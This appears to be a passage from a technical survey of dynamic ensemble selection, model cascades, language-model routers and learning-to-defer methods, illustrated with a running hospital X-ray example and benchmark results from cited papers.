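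K-Nearest Oracles Eliminate (KNORA-E) keeps only the models that labelled every neighbour correctly and lets them vote. If there are none, it drops the farthest neighbour and tries again until at least one model qualifies, as *K-Nearest Oracles Borderline Dynamic Classifier Ensemble Selection* (2018) describes. In the example, no model is right on all seven neighbours or on the nearest six, but model 1 is right on the nearest five, so the system answers "abnormal". OLA chose model 2, which was wrong on the X-ray most similar to the new one, because it gives every neighbour the same weight.

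If no model is right even on the nearest neighbour, the system uses all the models that tie for the best accuracy in the original region. *The choice of scaling technique matters for classification performance* (2022) describes a version in which the whole pool votes as soon as no model is perfect. That version would produce a two–two tie in this example, so a developer should check which one a software package uses.

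A related method, KNORA-Union, gives each model one vote for every neighbour it labelled correctly. "Abnormal" wins by ten votes to nine. Three of the nine votes come from model 4, which labelled six of the seven neighbours normal and was right only on normal ones. Cruz and colleagues describe a filter, FIRE-DES, that removes such models. When the neighbours include both normal and abnormal X-rays, it keeps only the models that labelled at least one of each correctly. Without model 4, the vote is ten to six. The filter matters most when one label is rare, because a model that calls every X-ray normal looks competent wherever nearly all the neighbours are normal.

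### The oracle limit

Researchers compare selection methods with an oracle, an imaginary selector that always picks a model that answers correctly if the pool contains one. Its accuracy is the upper limit for any method that chooses one model from that pool.

Real methods rarely come close to the oracle, partly because the oracle also benefits from luck. If ten models label each X-ray by coin toss, at least one is right 99.9% of the time, but no method could tell which one. Seven neighbours are also a very small sample. A model that is right on 60% of the cases in a region has a 3% chance of labelling all seven neighbours correctly, so about three models in a pool of 100 would look perfect.

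*Online local pool generation for dynamic* (2018) discusses a pool that contained a correct model for every training case, but selection methods could still miss that model. The paper suggests this is because the oracle measures the pool over all cases, whereas a selection method uses only the data near the new case.

*META-DES* (2018) likewise argues that local accuracy alone is not enough to approach the oracle. It trains another classifier to predict whether a given model will be right on a given case. The inputs include the model's results on each neighbour, its results on cases to which the pool gave similar answers, and the new case's distance from the model's decision boundary.

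### How well selection works

In the best-known comparison, published in 2018, Cruz, Sabourin and Cavalcanti tested 18 selection methods on 30 datasets, using a pool of 100 perceptrons (simple linear classifiers) and seven neighbours per case. Eight of the ten best methods combined several models instead of choosing one. Most methods did better than the best single model in the pool or a majority vote of all 100, but the top six only matched strong ordinary classifiers such as random forests, which average many decision trees. Dynamic selection performed well with weak models, but a developer who could train a random forest had little reason to use it.

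*Dynamic Ensemble Selection VS K-NN* (Cruz, Zakane and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar experiment, which tested whether the models are needed at all. The system could instead give the new case the most common label among its seven neighbours.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| META-DES.Oracle, an extended META-DES | 83.9% |
| META-DES | 83.2% |
| KNORA-Union | 81.7% |
| KNORA-E | 80.4% |
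| OLA | 79.9% |
| Most common label among seven neighbours | 77.4% |

The advantage came entirely from cases near the boundary between classes. When fewer than 40% of the neighbours had a different label from the new case, the neighbours' most common label was the best answer. When about 70% did, that label was right only about 5% of the time, while the best selection methods were right more than half the time. A majority vote almost always fails when most neighbours have the wrong label, so the size of this gap means little. But the results do suggest saving computation by using selection only when the neighbours' labels disagree.

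Later evidence is more limited. *Local learning for dynamic ensemble selection* (De Araujo Souza, 2023) reports that a method that builds its pool of models around each new case did better than random forests and several selection methods on data with many features. The older methods are easy to test because *DESlib* (Cruz, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) provides them in an open-source Python library.

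### Cascades

The methods above select models by accuracy, without accounting for the resources each model uses. A cascade orders models from the least resource-intensive to the most. The system runs the first model and accepts its answer if the confidence is above a threshold. Otherwise it runs the next model and checks again. If it reaches the last model, it accepts that model's answer regardless of confidence.

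Suppose the hospital's classifier costs 1 per image, and a larger model costs 10 and is right on 92% of group B and 70% of group C. The first model runs on every image.

| Images sent to the large model | Accuracy | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.6% | 1 |
| C | 91.6% | 2 |
| B | 93.0% | 3 |
| B and C | 94.0% | 4 |

If the large model is also right on 98% of group A, running it alone on every image would give the same 94.0% accuracy at a cost of 10.

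A confidence threshold cannot produce the third row. The classifier is least sure about group C, so any threshold that sends group B to the large model also sends group C. But the large model adds 12 percentage points in B and 10 in C. If the hospital can make only 100 calls, using a threshold would send group C and gain 10 correct answers, whereas sending half of group B would gain 12.

Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, prove that the best rule is to call the second model when

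$$P(\text{model 2 is right} \mid x) - P(\text{model 1 is right} \mid x) > c,$$

where $c$ is the cost of the call, measured in errors. With $c$ at 0.11, the hospital would send only group B. If the second model were always right, this would be Chow's rule.

A threshold on the first model's confidence is just as good if that confidence ranks cases in the same order as this difference. It does so when the second model is equally accurate on every case, and roughly does so when both models are generalists and the second is simply better. This second situation may explain why confidence thresholds work well in many ordinary tasks. Jitkrittum and colleagues demonstrate three situations in which they don't.

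In one experiment, a small network trained on all of ImageNet could call a larger specialist network, trained on every dog photograph but only a few percent of the others. The confidence threshold sent the larger network many photographs of other things, which it classified poorly. In another experiment, the researchers gave random labels to the training images of up to 25 of CIFAR-100's 100 classes. Neither model could do better than chance on those classes, so calling the larger one for them wasted computation. The last experiment changed the mix of labels between training and testing by giving most classes only 50 training images instead of 500, while keeping them as common as the rest in the test. The larger network did better than the small one on these classes, but the small network's confidence did not reflect this.

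Comparing both models' confidence would help when the second model is a specialist, but the system would have to run that model, which needs more computation, on every case. Jitkrittum and colleagues instead ran both models on held-out cases and trained a very small network to predict the difference in their correctness from the first model's probabilities. This rule beat the threshold in all three situations, but it gained little when the second model was a generalist, and in one test it fitted the training data much better than new images. A developer should probably start with a threshold and train such a rule only if the second model has known weak areas.

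### Routers for language models

A cascade runs the cheap model even when it discards the answer. A router avoids this by choosing a model before any of them answers. In the hospital example, a perfect router would send group A to the cheap model and the rest to the large one, at an average cost of 3.7 instead of 4. No image would wait for two models in turn. However, the router would have to recognise the groups without the cheap model's confidence. Routing is popular for language models, where one model can cost many times as much as another and confidence in a free-text answer is hard to measure.

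Many routers estimate the chance $\hat q_i$ that model $i$ will answer a query correctly and the cost $\hat c_i$ of its answer, then choose the model with the highest

$$\hat q_i - \lambda\,\hat c_i,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the importance of cost. As *LLMRouter* (2026) explains, training a router requires the result and cost of every candidate model on every training query. Errors in grading carry over into the router. *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026) warns against relying only on a language model to grade answers to knowledge questions when the correct answers are available.

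The simplest router that uses such a table of results is OLA in a new setting. It converts each query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, finds the nearest training queries and picks the model that did best on them. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang et al., 2026) compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks and found this one at or near the top on all of them. The best method had an average accuracy of 77.0%, and this one was 0.06 percentage points lower.

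Even the best routers were 10.6 to 29.4 points below the oracle. Luck explains little of this gap. On one benchmark, Lu and colleagues sampled each model's answer ten times and counted a model as correct only if most of its answers were, which lowered the oracle's accuracy only from 82.7% to 81.7%. Most of the gap came from queries that few models could answer. The routers kept choosing the models that were strongest overall, although a weaker model often had the right answer.

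Eight routers improved slightly, by 1.24 points on average, when Lu and colleagues increased the number of training queries from 23,000 to 302,000, used a larger network to represent the queries and retrained that network for routing. The nearest-neighbour router reached the same average accuracy with the extra data and larger network but without the retraining. Lu and colleagues suspect that the query alone does not contain enough information. They suggest also giving the router part of a model's attempt or the model's confidence, which is the kind of evidence a cascade already uses.

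However, the few direct comparisons do not yet favour cascades. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested several routers and a cascade called FrugalGPT on 13 leading models. The baseline used GPT-5, the most accurate single model, for every query. The best routers were up to 4% more accurate than GPT-5, or up to 31.7% cheaper at the same accuracy. FrugalGPT could not easily cut costs without losing accuracy. This is only one cascade, so the result may reflect FrugalGPT more than cascades in general.

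The most successful router in this benchmark, Avengers-Pro, groups queries into clusters, much like the older selection methods. The commercial router OpenRouter was 24.7% less accurate than GPT-5, although it chose from its own set of models, which Li and colleagues could not change.

*Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (Wang, White and colleagues, 2026) tested six commercial routers in October 2026 against an even simpler baseline, which picks at random between two models, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Opus 5, in proportions that give the same average cost as the router. The table shows how each router's accuracy differed from the baseline's, in percentage points.

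| Router | Best setting | Worst setting |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM Semantic Router | −1.0 | only one tested |
| Nadir | −1.4 | −1.8 |
| OpenRouter | −2.0 | −8.8 |
| Microsoft Azure | −2.2 | −8.4 |
| Not Diamond | −4.1 | −8.8 |
| Orca | −10.5 | only one tested |

No router beat random choice. Only the vLLM router did not perform significantly worse, and the researchers had fitted that router to their own training data. The routers also failed to beat random choice when it was limited to the models each router could use.

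The choice of models explains much of this. Gemini 3.7 Flash was only 1.6 points less accurate than Opus 5 and cost 96% less, so always using it came close to the best result. Many of the routers sent queries to models that were both worse and more expensive than another option. Even with perfect knowledge of each query's difficulty, a set of two models was never more than one point below the best larger set.

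Wang and colleagues also found that the routers' choices had little to do with difficulty. They explain this with a standard model of test results, in which a language model of ability $\theta$ answers a query of difficulty $d$ correctly with probability $\sigma(\theta - d)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The gain from using the stronger of two models is

$$\sigma(\theta_1 - d) - \sigma(\theta_2 - d).$$

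The same difference decides when a cascade should call its second model. If the two models have abilities of 2 and 0, the stronger one is 46 percentage points more likely to succeed at a difficulty of 1, but only 4 points more likely at a difficulty of 5, where both nearly always fail. A router that maximises accuracy for a given cost therefore gains little by sending the hardest queries to the strong model. Wang and colleagues think it should do so anyway, because users would want the best attempt, though they acknowledge that this is a judgement rather than a finding.

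The same objective rewards routers for using the strong model when its answer will be short and therefore cheap. In one test, sending the 20% of queries with the shortest answers to the strong model gave an accuracy of 59.5%. Sending the hardest 20% instead gave an accuracy 1.6 points higher, but cost over 60 times as much. In five of the 14 settings, the commercial routers tended to send queries with shorter answers to more expensive models, although queries with longer answers were usually harder.

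The results of the two benchmarks seem to conflict on whether routing saves money, but the models tested were very different. In Li and colleagues' set, some cheap models matched the expensive ones on certain mathematics and question-answering tasks, so a router could save money by recognising the task. Wang and colleagues' cheap model was nearly as good overall as their best one. They built a router that did respond to difficulty, but its accuracy too was no better than choosing between the same two models at random. Their queries came from benchmarks and were all in English, so routing might help more with a company's own queries.

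Companies use routers anyway. According to Li and colleagues, GPT-5 and HuggingChat Omni both route queries as they arrive. *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* cites savings of about 30% for Amazon Bedrock's router, which chooses between models of the same family. A saving is hard to interpret without the accompanying accuracy, because sending random queries to a cheaper model also saves money. Before paying for a router, a developer should test it on their own queries against the best single model and a random mix of models at the same cost.

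### Why people need different methods

Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) use the same mathematics for people and models. Each decision-maker $j$ has a cost $c_j(x, y)$ on each case, for example 1 for a wrong answer, and the system learns to choose the decision-maker with the lowest expected cost.

Apart from the plain confidence threshold, the methods in this section depend on running every model on every labelled case. Such data are much harder to obtain for people than for models. Li and colleagues collected more than 390,000 answers from 33 models, which used about $2,800 in fees and 1,000 hours on graphics processors. If the hospital buys a new scanner, it can rerun all its models on a new selection set overnight.

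A radiologist cannot read hundreds of thousands of images for this purpose, and Ruggieri and Pugnana note that an expert's answers typically exist for only a small sample of cases. If the radiologist has read one in twenty images in the selection set, the system has to search through about 140 neighbours to find seven with the radiologist's answer. The farthest of these may have little in common with the new X-ray, so the results on them are weaker evidence of how well the radiologist would read it.

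## Estimating whether the person or the machine is more likely to be right

To decide who should answer a case, the system needs to estimate how likely the expert and the classifier each are to label it correctly. It must learn the expert's chance from the expert's readings, which are scarce.

### The deferral rule

Let $q(x)$ be the expert's chance of being right on case $x$, and $c$ the cost of asking, measured in errors. If the classifier's probabilities are accurate, its answer has an expected loss of $1 - \max_k p_k(x)$. The expert's answer has an expected loss of $1 - q(x)$, plus the cost $c$. The system should therefore

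$$\text{defer } x \text{ if } q(x) - c > \max_k p_k(x).$$

This is the cascade rule with a person as the second model. The table applies it to the hospital's 1,000 X-rays and leaves out the cost of asking the person.

| Images deferred | Right answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 906 | 90.6% |
| C, the 100 least confident | 901 | 90.1% |
| 100 from B | 916 | 91.6% |
| B and C | 921 | 92.1% |
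| B | 926 | 92.6% |
| All | 900 | 90.0% |

A system that defers the images it is least sure about sends group C to the radiologist and does worse than a system that defers nothing. In group B, the radiologist adds ten percentage points of accuracy, so deferring these images is worthwhile if $c$ is below 0.10. If the radiologist has time for only some images, the system should defer those with the highest $q(x) - \max_k p_k(x)$. *Differentiable Learning Under Triage* proves that for any given model and amount of deferral, the best policy is a threshold rule.

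Nalisnick and colleagues point out that an expert can beat the best possible classifier only by knowing something missing from $x$. Real classifiers are seldom the best possible, so a radiologist who sees the same images as the classifier may still be more accurate on some of them.

### Modelling both kinds of error

The simplest way to estimate $q(x)$ is to group held-out cases by the classifier's confidence and compare the two accuracies within each group, as the medical system CoDoC does. For the hospital, this would show that the radiologist is better than the classifier at a confidence of 0.80 and worse at 0.98 and 0.60. Even with 100 readings per group, the radiologist's estimated accuracy has a standard error of three percentage points in B and five in C. The hospital would almost certainly reach the right decision about B, but the radiologist would have about a 15% chance of wrongly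 appearing better than the classifier in C.

A classifier's confidence can't distinguish between two cases that are equally hard for the classifier but differ in difficulty for the expert. In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) instead predicted the machine's and the doctors' errors separately. The task was to decide from retinal photographs whether patients with diabetes needed to see a specialist. A large network made the diagnosis, and two small networks used its internal features to estimate, for each photograph, the chance that the large network was wrong and the chance that a doctor would be. The system ranked the photographs by the difference between the two estimates and left to the machine those on which the doctors' predicted error was highest relative to the machine's.

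The doctors could then spend the time saved on the remaining photographs. If the machine grades half of all the photographs, the doctors can read each of the others twice for the same total work. Raghu and colleagues tested this on photographs that several doctors had graded separately and then discussed until they agreed on a grade, which served as the correct answer.

| Who decides | Error rate |
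|---|---|
| Doctors | about 5.5% |
| Machine | about 4% |
| Machine and doctors, divided by predicted error | about 3.5% |

Dividing the work helped even though the doctors were less likely to err than the machine on only about 5% of the photographs. Part of the gain came from the extra readings. If three radiologists were each right on 90% of group B and their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right on 97.2%. If they all failed on the same images, the vote would be right on 90%, the same as one radiologist. A hospital that doesn't use the time its doctors save for second opinions should expect a smaller improvement.

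Using the machine's own uncertainty, with no model of the doctors, also gave better results than either party alone, though not as good as using the two error models. Ranking the photographs by the true difference in error did much better than both methods. This is impossible in practice, but it suggests that predicting errors better could help more than diagnosing slightly better. The error models may have fallen short partly because the model of human error was trained to predict whether doctors would disagree with each other, so it misses any mistake that they all make.

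Raghu and colleagues also looked for photographs that a hospital might automate even if it considered a machine's error far worse than a doctor's. When the photographs were ranked by the two error models, the first 44% contained no machine errors, compared with 35% when they were ranked by the machine's uncertainty. But a machine that makes no errors on 500 test images could still have a true error rate of about 0.6%. On a second dataset with noisier labels, two early mistakes in one of three runs cut the error-free share from 24% to 10%.

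All of this works with a finished classifier, whereas joint training also adapts the classifier to the expert.

### Missing and misleading labels

Doctors had already graded the retinal photographs, often several times. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022) use payment fraud to explain why such data are rare. A model screens thousands of purchases a day, and analysts have time to review perhaps 5% of them. Methods that need an analyst's answer on every training case would require a great deal of extra work, and even more with several analysts, because each would have to review the same purchases.

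The available human answers come from an unrepresentative selection of cases, since analysts mostly see purchases that were difficult for the model. Suppose the hospital has so far sent the radiologist only the images with the lowest classifier confidence. All the readings then come from group C, where the radiologist is right 55% of the time. A model fitted to them may well predict similar results in group B and so not send those images to the radiologist, who would do better on them than the classifier. The same problem arises whenever a deferral system already in use needs an update, because nobody has read the images it didn't defer.

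*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) studies a system that finds out after each case only whether the decision-maker it chose was right, and that has to randomise its choices. A hospital could randomise on a small scale by sending the radiologist a random sample of all images, including those the classifier labels with high confidence.

Sometimes the decision itself prevents anyone from learning the true label. A bank that declines a purchase never learns whether it was fraudulent, so it can't tell whether the analyst who declined it was right. It does learn of fraud among the purchases it accepts. Leitão and colleagues suggest comparing decision-makers on how many purchases they decline and how much fraud they let through, which requires no labels for the declined purchases.

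The true labels may also come from the same expert the system is meant to assess. If the hospital records the radiologist's own reading as the diagnosis, the radiologist will appear to be right every time, and the deferral rule will send every image to them. Having a separate panel label the images avoids the most obvious form of this problem, but a biopsy or the later course of the illness would be better where available.

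### Filling in the missing answers

Experts' mistakes often follow a pattern that a model can learn from a sample. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) gives the example of CIFAR-10H, in which people were right on 91.0% of cats and 97.8% of horses. The paper trains a model to predict where the expert errs, using the images the expert has labelled, then uses the model's predictions in place of the missing labels.

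*Learning to Defer with Limited Expert Predictions* (Hemmer, Thede and colleagues, 2023) reduces the number of expert answers needed by first training a network on the true labels, which are more plentiful. This network turns each image into a list of features, which a second model uses to predict whether the expert would be right. That is easier than predicting the expert's exact answer. The second model also learns from images the expert hasn't seen. When it is confident about a slightly altered copy of such an image, its prediction becomes the training target for a heavily altered copy. Finally, the method generates an artificial expert answer for each of these images, using the true label if the model expects the expert to be right and a random wrong label otherwise.

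In a test with 40 answers from a simulated expert, the artificial answers scored 79.7 out of 100 for matching the expert's performance, compared with 68.8 for the same learning algorithm without the pretrained features. With 5,000 answers, a much simpler classifier on the same features did best, so the elaborate training on unread images seems to help mainly when expert answers are very scarce.

On chest X-rays with real radiologists' readings and labels from a separate panel, six readings per class were enough for every deferral method tested to do better than the radiologist or the model alone. On average, the systems reached 98.96% of the accuracy they achieved with a complete set of readings. Even this small loss matters because the benefit of deferral is also small. In the running example, 98.96% of 92.6% is 91.6%, so the hospital would lose about half of the two points it gained by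 deferring group B.

*Probabilistic Learning to Defer* (Nguyen, Do and Carneiro, 2025) uses an algorithm called expectation-maximisation to train a deferral system when some of the experts' answers are missing. The algorithm alternates between estimating and retraining. It uses the current model of each expert to estimate the probabilities of that expert's missing answers, and also estimates who should decide each case. It then retrains the models on the real answers and these estimates. In tests on several image collections with 30%, 50% or 70% of the answers removed, the method matched or outperformed earlier ones.

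However, Nguyen and colleagues removed the answers at random. Leitão and colleagues object that real answers are not missing at random, and that filling in the missing ones can fail when the cases the expert read differ from the cases the expert didn't read. The method might still work on a hospital's records, but these tests can't show that it would. A developer could run a more realistic test by hiding the expert's answers on all the cases where the classifier was confident.

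If the hospital can still choose which images the radiologist reads, selecting them deliberately may work better than sampling at random. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* designs active learning schemes, in which the algorithm selects cases for the expert to label and tries to need as few labels as possible. *No Need for Learning to Defer* (2025) uses conformal prediction to avoid training a deferral model. But a prediction set reflects only the classifier's uncertainty, so the hospital would still need other evidence that the radiologist helps only in B.

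### Using both answers

Deferral discards either the expert's answer or the model's. If the expert is going to look at the case anyway, the system can combine the two. *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration* (Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers, 2021) does this with a confusion matrix, a table of how often the expert gives each answer for each true label. Here is one for a hypothetical radiologist.

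| | Answers "abnormal" | Answers "normal" |
|---|---|---|
| Image is abnormal | 80% | 20% |
| Image is normal | 10% | 90% |

Let $\varphi_{ij}$ be the chance that the person answers $i$ when the truth is $j$, and $m_j(x)$ the classifier's calibrated probability for label $j$. If the person answers $i$, the combined probability of label $j$ is

$$P(y = j \mid i, x) = \frac{\varphi_{ij}\, m_j(x)}{\sum_k \varphi_{ik}\, m_k(x)}.$$

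Suppose the classifier gives an image a 70% chance of being abnormal and the radiologist answers "normal". The weight for "abnormal" is 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.14 and the weight for "normal" is 0.90 × 0.30 = 0.27, so the combined probability of "normal" is 0.27/0.41, or 66%. The system would therefore use the radiologist's answer. It would use the classifier's answer only if the classifier's probability for "abnormal" were above 82%.

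On two sets of photographs, the combination had a much lower error rate than either party.

| Photographs | Classifier | Person | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H, 10 labels | 6.10% | 4.62% | 2.85% |
| ImageNet-16H, 16 labels, distorted images | 11.1% | 9.99% | 6.62% |

On CIFAR-10H, the method did not combine the person's and classifier's answers effectively when it used only the classifier's chosen label instead of its probabilities. With probabilities, it needed as few as ten images with both a human answer and a true label. Ten answers are too few to estimate a table with 100 cells, so the method starts by assuming that the person is about as accurate as the classifier was in training and adjusts the table from there. The success with ten answers is probably due more to this assumption than to anything the system learned about the person. A version based on expectation-maximisation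 needs no true labels but requires more human answers.

A single confusion matrix also averages over easy and hard cases. Suppose the hospital's matrix shows that the radiologist is 90% accurate on both labels. When the radiologist and the classifier disagree, the system follows the classifier if its confidence is 0.98 and the radiologist if it is 0.80 or 0.60. The system's accuracy is 92.1%, the same as from deferring B and C, because the matrix doesn't show that the radiologist is weaker in C. In general, the person must also answer every case, so the hospital loses the time that deferral would save.

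The formula assumes that once the true label is known, the person's answer and the classifier's probabilities are independent. The assumption fails if, for example, a blurred image misleads both. Kerrigan and colleagues found only weak dependence in their two datasets, but Nalisnick and colleagues show how the formula can count the same evidence twice. Suppose the classifier has extracted everything the image can reveal and correctly gives a 70% chance of "abnormal". A radiologist who sees only that image also answers "abnormal". The radiologist's answer adds no information, so the probability should stay at 70%, but the formula raises it to 0.56/0.59, or 95%.

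When a person and a classifier use the same evidence, combining their predictions can count it twice, so a better-calibrated classifier can give a worse combination. Nalisnick and colleagues varied the calibration of a classifier on ImageNet-16H, and the best-calibrated version never gave the best combination. They then used photographs of skin lesions and simulated the human with other models. The best-calibrated classifier gave the best combination when the simulated human had only the patient's age and sex and the location of the lesion. When the simulated human had only the photograph that the classifier used, the worst-calibrated classifier gave the highest combined accuracy.

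Kerrigan and colleagues, by contrast, found that calibration improved the combination. Both results could hold if a slightly too cautious classifier makes up for the double counting, while a far too confident one outweighs the person's judgment. The safest temperature is probably the one that makes the combination most accurate on held-out cases.

### How finely the rejector must see

A system that defers avoids double counting because only one party answers. But the rejector must identify where each party is more accurate, and ordinary calibration does not guarantee that it can. Suppose the hospital's rejector can separate group A from the rest but not B from C. The radiologist is right on 235 of the 300 images in B and C, so the rejector estimates $q(x)$ at 78.3% for all of them. This estimate is calibrated, but it is below the classifier's accuracy in B (80%) and above it in C (60%). The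 system therefore keeps B and defers C, the opposite of the best policy, and accuracy falls to 90.1%. A cruder estimate, the radiologist's overall accuracy of 90% for every image, would have given 92.1%.

Nalisnick and colleagues prove that a calibrated rejector makes the best possible decisions if and only if it can separate the cases on which the expert is better from all the others. They recommend giving it the classifier's probabilities as an input, which many deferral systems don't do. This would solve the problem here, since the confidence is 0.80 in B and 0.60 in C. The rejector needs more detail when the expert's strengths are more intricate, and a rejector with enough detail to capture all of them might make the expert unnecessary.

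If the expert uses information that the system doesn't have, no amount of training data may be enough to estimate reliably which of them is more likely to be right. Suppose that 20 of the 100 patients in group C have an earlier X-ray on file, which only the radiologist uses. The radiologist is right on 15 of those 20 patients and on 40 of the other 80, while the classifier is right on 60% of each set. A rejector that receives only the new image compares the radiologist's average of 55% with the classifier's 60% and defers no patients. If it also had a record of which patients had an earlier X-ray, it would defer those 20 and gain three right answers.

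This loss disappears only if the hidden information never changes who is more likely to be right. Nalisnick and colleagues therefore consider combination more natural than deferral when the expert has much information that the system lacks, because the expert's answer reflects that information. A simpler remedy may sometimes be available. In this example, the rejector needs only a note that an earlier X-ray exists.

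### No free lunch

*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that no shortcut such as following whichever party says it is more confident is safe, even if both parties are perfectly calibrated. An example uses 240 hypothetical patients. For half the patients in each row, the classifier is the first party and the radiologist is the second, and for the other half they swap.

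| Patients | Truth | First party's chance of "abnormal" | Second party's chance of "abnormal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Normal | 70% | 40% |
| 140 | Abnormal | 70% | 100% |
| 40 | Abnormal | 40% | 100% |

The person and the classifier are both calibrated. For example, the classifier gives 100 patients a 70% probability of being abnormal, and 70 of them are. Each alone is correct for 190 of 240 patients, or 79%. Following the more confident of the two means answering "abnormal" every time, which is correct for only 180, or 75%. Averaging the two probabilities gives the same result, so both rules do worse than either the person or the classifier alone.

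The theorem covers every fixed rule that turns calibrated probabilities into one of two labels. If the rule is never less accurate than the least accurate party, it must always follow the same party, except in ties and cases where another party is completely certain. The exception for certainty can be useful, as in the example, where following the classifier unless the radiologist is certain gives 210 right answers, or 87.5%. Being 95% sure isn't enough, because a probability that is right on average may be badly wrong in the cases where the other party disagrees.

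From past cases with both parties' answers, the system could learn that the combination of 70% and 40% always means "normal", and then label all 240 patients correctly. According to Peng and colleagues, the theorem no longer applies if there is data on how the parties' answers and the truth occur together, or if the parties are independent. A hospital can't guarantee independence, so it can hardly avoid collecting the radiologist's readings, however good the classifier's confidence score is.

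The theorem is about the worst case, so it doesn't show how often simple rules fail in practice. It also depends on measuring loss by the number of errors. If the system reports a probability and its loss is the squared error, averaging the two parties' probabilities never gives a higher loss than that of the worse party. Peng and colleagues leave open what happens with more than two labels.

### Cases that are hard for both

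None of these methods helps much with group C. If the person and the classifier make independent errors there, they agree on 51 of the 100 images and are right on 33 of those, or 65%, so even an answer they agree on is a poor basis for treatment. On the other 49, where they disagree, the classifier is right 55% of the time.

In *A²C* (Tariq, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2024), the system first decides whether the classifier can answer, and if not, it defers to an expert. The paper adds a third stage for cases the expert can't decide either, in which the expert and an AI assistant look for more evidence together. In computer security, for example, they might examine network logs and reports on recent attacks.

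| Test | Classifier alone | With deferral | With joint exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 37.4% | 64.8% | up to 81.2% |
| KDDCup99 network attacks | 33.4% | 35.2% | up to 96.2% |

Tariq and colleagues deliberately included classes the classifier had never seen, which explains its low scores. They also simulated the experts and the joint exploration, so the last column shows how much joint exploration could add if the search for evidence succeeds. Real analysts may find less.

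For the hospital, more evidence could mean a side view or a different kind of scan. The deferral rule can include this option by comparing its expected accuracy, minus a penalty for gathering the evidence, with the other two options. If a scan led to the right diagnosis for 95 of the 100 patients in group C, it would be worth ordering as long as the penalty was below 0.35 errors per patient. If neither a scan nor a second view is available, the system can still use the classifier's answer, but the doctor should know that it is wrong four times in ten.

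## Training a classifier to defer to one expert

The previous section mostly added deferral rules to finished classifiers. A developer can also train the classifier and the rejector together, so that the classifier does well on the cases it will actually decide. The aim is then to minimise the error of the whole system,

$$L(f,g) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,g(X)\,\mathbf{1}[f(X)\neq Y] + (1-g(X))\,\mathbf{1}[h(X)\neq Y]\,\bigr],$$

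where $g(x)$ is 1 if the classifier answers and 0 if the system defers, and $h(x)$ is the expert's answer. This is the loss that Madras and colleagues introduced, with every error counted as 1. If asking the expert has a cost $c$, the loss also includes $c\,(1-g(X))$.

### The most accurate classifier may be the wrong partner

Suppose a hospital has 100 X-rays and a simple classifier that measures only the brightness of one region in each X-ray and can apply only one cut-off to that brightness.

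| Brightness | Images | Truth | Radiologist right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 | Normal | 50% |
| Medium | 20 | Abnormal | 50% |
| High | 60 | Normal | 100% |

Calling every image normal is right for 80 images, and no cut-off does better. The radiologist alone also gets 80 right. If the developer keeps the classifier that calls every image normal and adds the best deferral rule, the radiologist takes the images of medium brightness and the system gets 90 right.

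A different classifier puts the cut-off between low and medium brightness and labels every image above it abnormal. By itself, it would be right on only 40 images. But those are all the images of low and medium brightness, so if the radiologist reads the rest, the system makes no errors.

A classifier with two cut-offs could label all 100 images correctly, and the conflict would disappear. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* proves more generally that, with unlimited data and an unlimited choice of models, the best classifier is the same with or without an expert, because it always gives the most probable label. Joint training can therefore help only if the model is too simple or there is too little data.

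Too little data is the more common problem. The same paper simulated an expert who was always right on five of CIFAR-10's ten labels and guessed on the others. With 2,000 training images, joint training was 70.1% accurate, compared with 62.3% for separately training a classifier and a model of the expert's errors. With the full training set, the advantage of joint training averaged only 1.0 percentage point across experts of different strengths.

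*Differentiable Learning Under Triage* trains a classifier to complement the expert. According to Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) in *Who Should Predict?*, it repeatedly trains the classifier on the cases where the classifier outperforms the expert, then fits a rejector to predict which of the two has the higher error on each case.

### Why the loss needs a substitute

A neural network learns through small changes to its weights, each in the direction that lowers the loss. A small change usually doesn't alter any of the network's answers, so the number of errors stays the same and can't be used to choose the direction.

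The problem is hard even for linear models. Mozannar and colleagues consider data that some linear classifier and linear rejector could together handle without errors. They prove that no efficient algorithm can always find a pair with an error rate even slightly below 50%, unless the problem classes NP and RP are the same, which most computer scientists think is false. Without deferral, an error-free linear classifier is easy to find if one exists. The proof uses an expert who always answers "normal", so the system answers "abnormal" only when the rejector does not defer and the classifier answers "abnormal". Training must therefore find two linear boundaries at once, which is a known hard problem.

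Developers therefore minimise a surrogate loss, a smooth substitute for the error count. One obvious choice is to average the classifier's training loss and the expert's errors, weighted by the probability that the system defers. Madras and colleagues used a loss of this kind. When *Consistent Estimators* tested a version of it on CIFAR-10, the system learned never to defer. As the network memorised its training images, its own loss approached zero while the expert's errors stayed constant, so deferring never lowered the training loss.

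### Deferral as an extra label

*Consistent Estimators* instead treats deferral as one more label. The network computes a raw score for each of the $K$ labels and one for deferral, written $\perp$, and softmax turns all $K+1$ scores into shares $s_1, \dots, s_K, s_\perp$ that add up to 1. The loss on a case with true label $y$ is

$$-\log s_y - \mathbf{1}[h(x)=y]\,\log s_\perp.$$

An existing network needs only one more output, for deferral, and a different loss. If the expert was wrong on a training example, the loss is the ordinary one for the true label. If the expert was right, training rewards both the true label and deferral. The system defers a new case when deferral scores higher than every label.

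Let $p_k$ be the true probability of label $k$ for a case, and $q$ the expert's chance of being right on it. The expected loss is

$$-\sum_k p_k \log s_k - q \log s_\perp.$$

The weights $p_k$ and $q$ add up to $1+q$, and the sum is smallest when the shares are proportional to them:

$$s_k = \frac{p_k}{1+q}, \qquad s_\perp = \frac{q}{1+q}.$$

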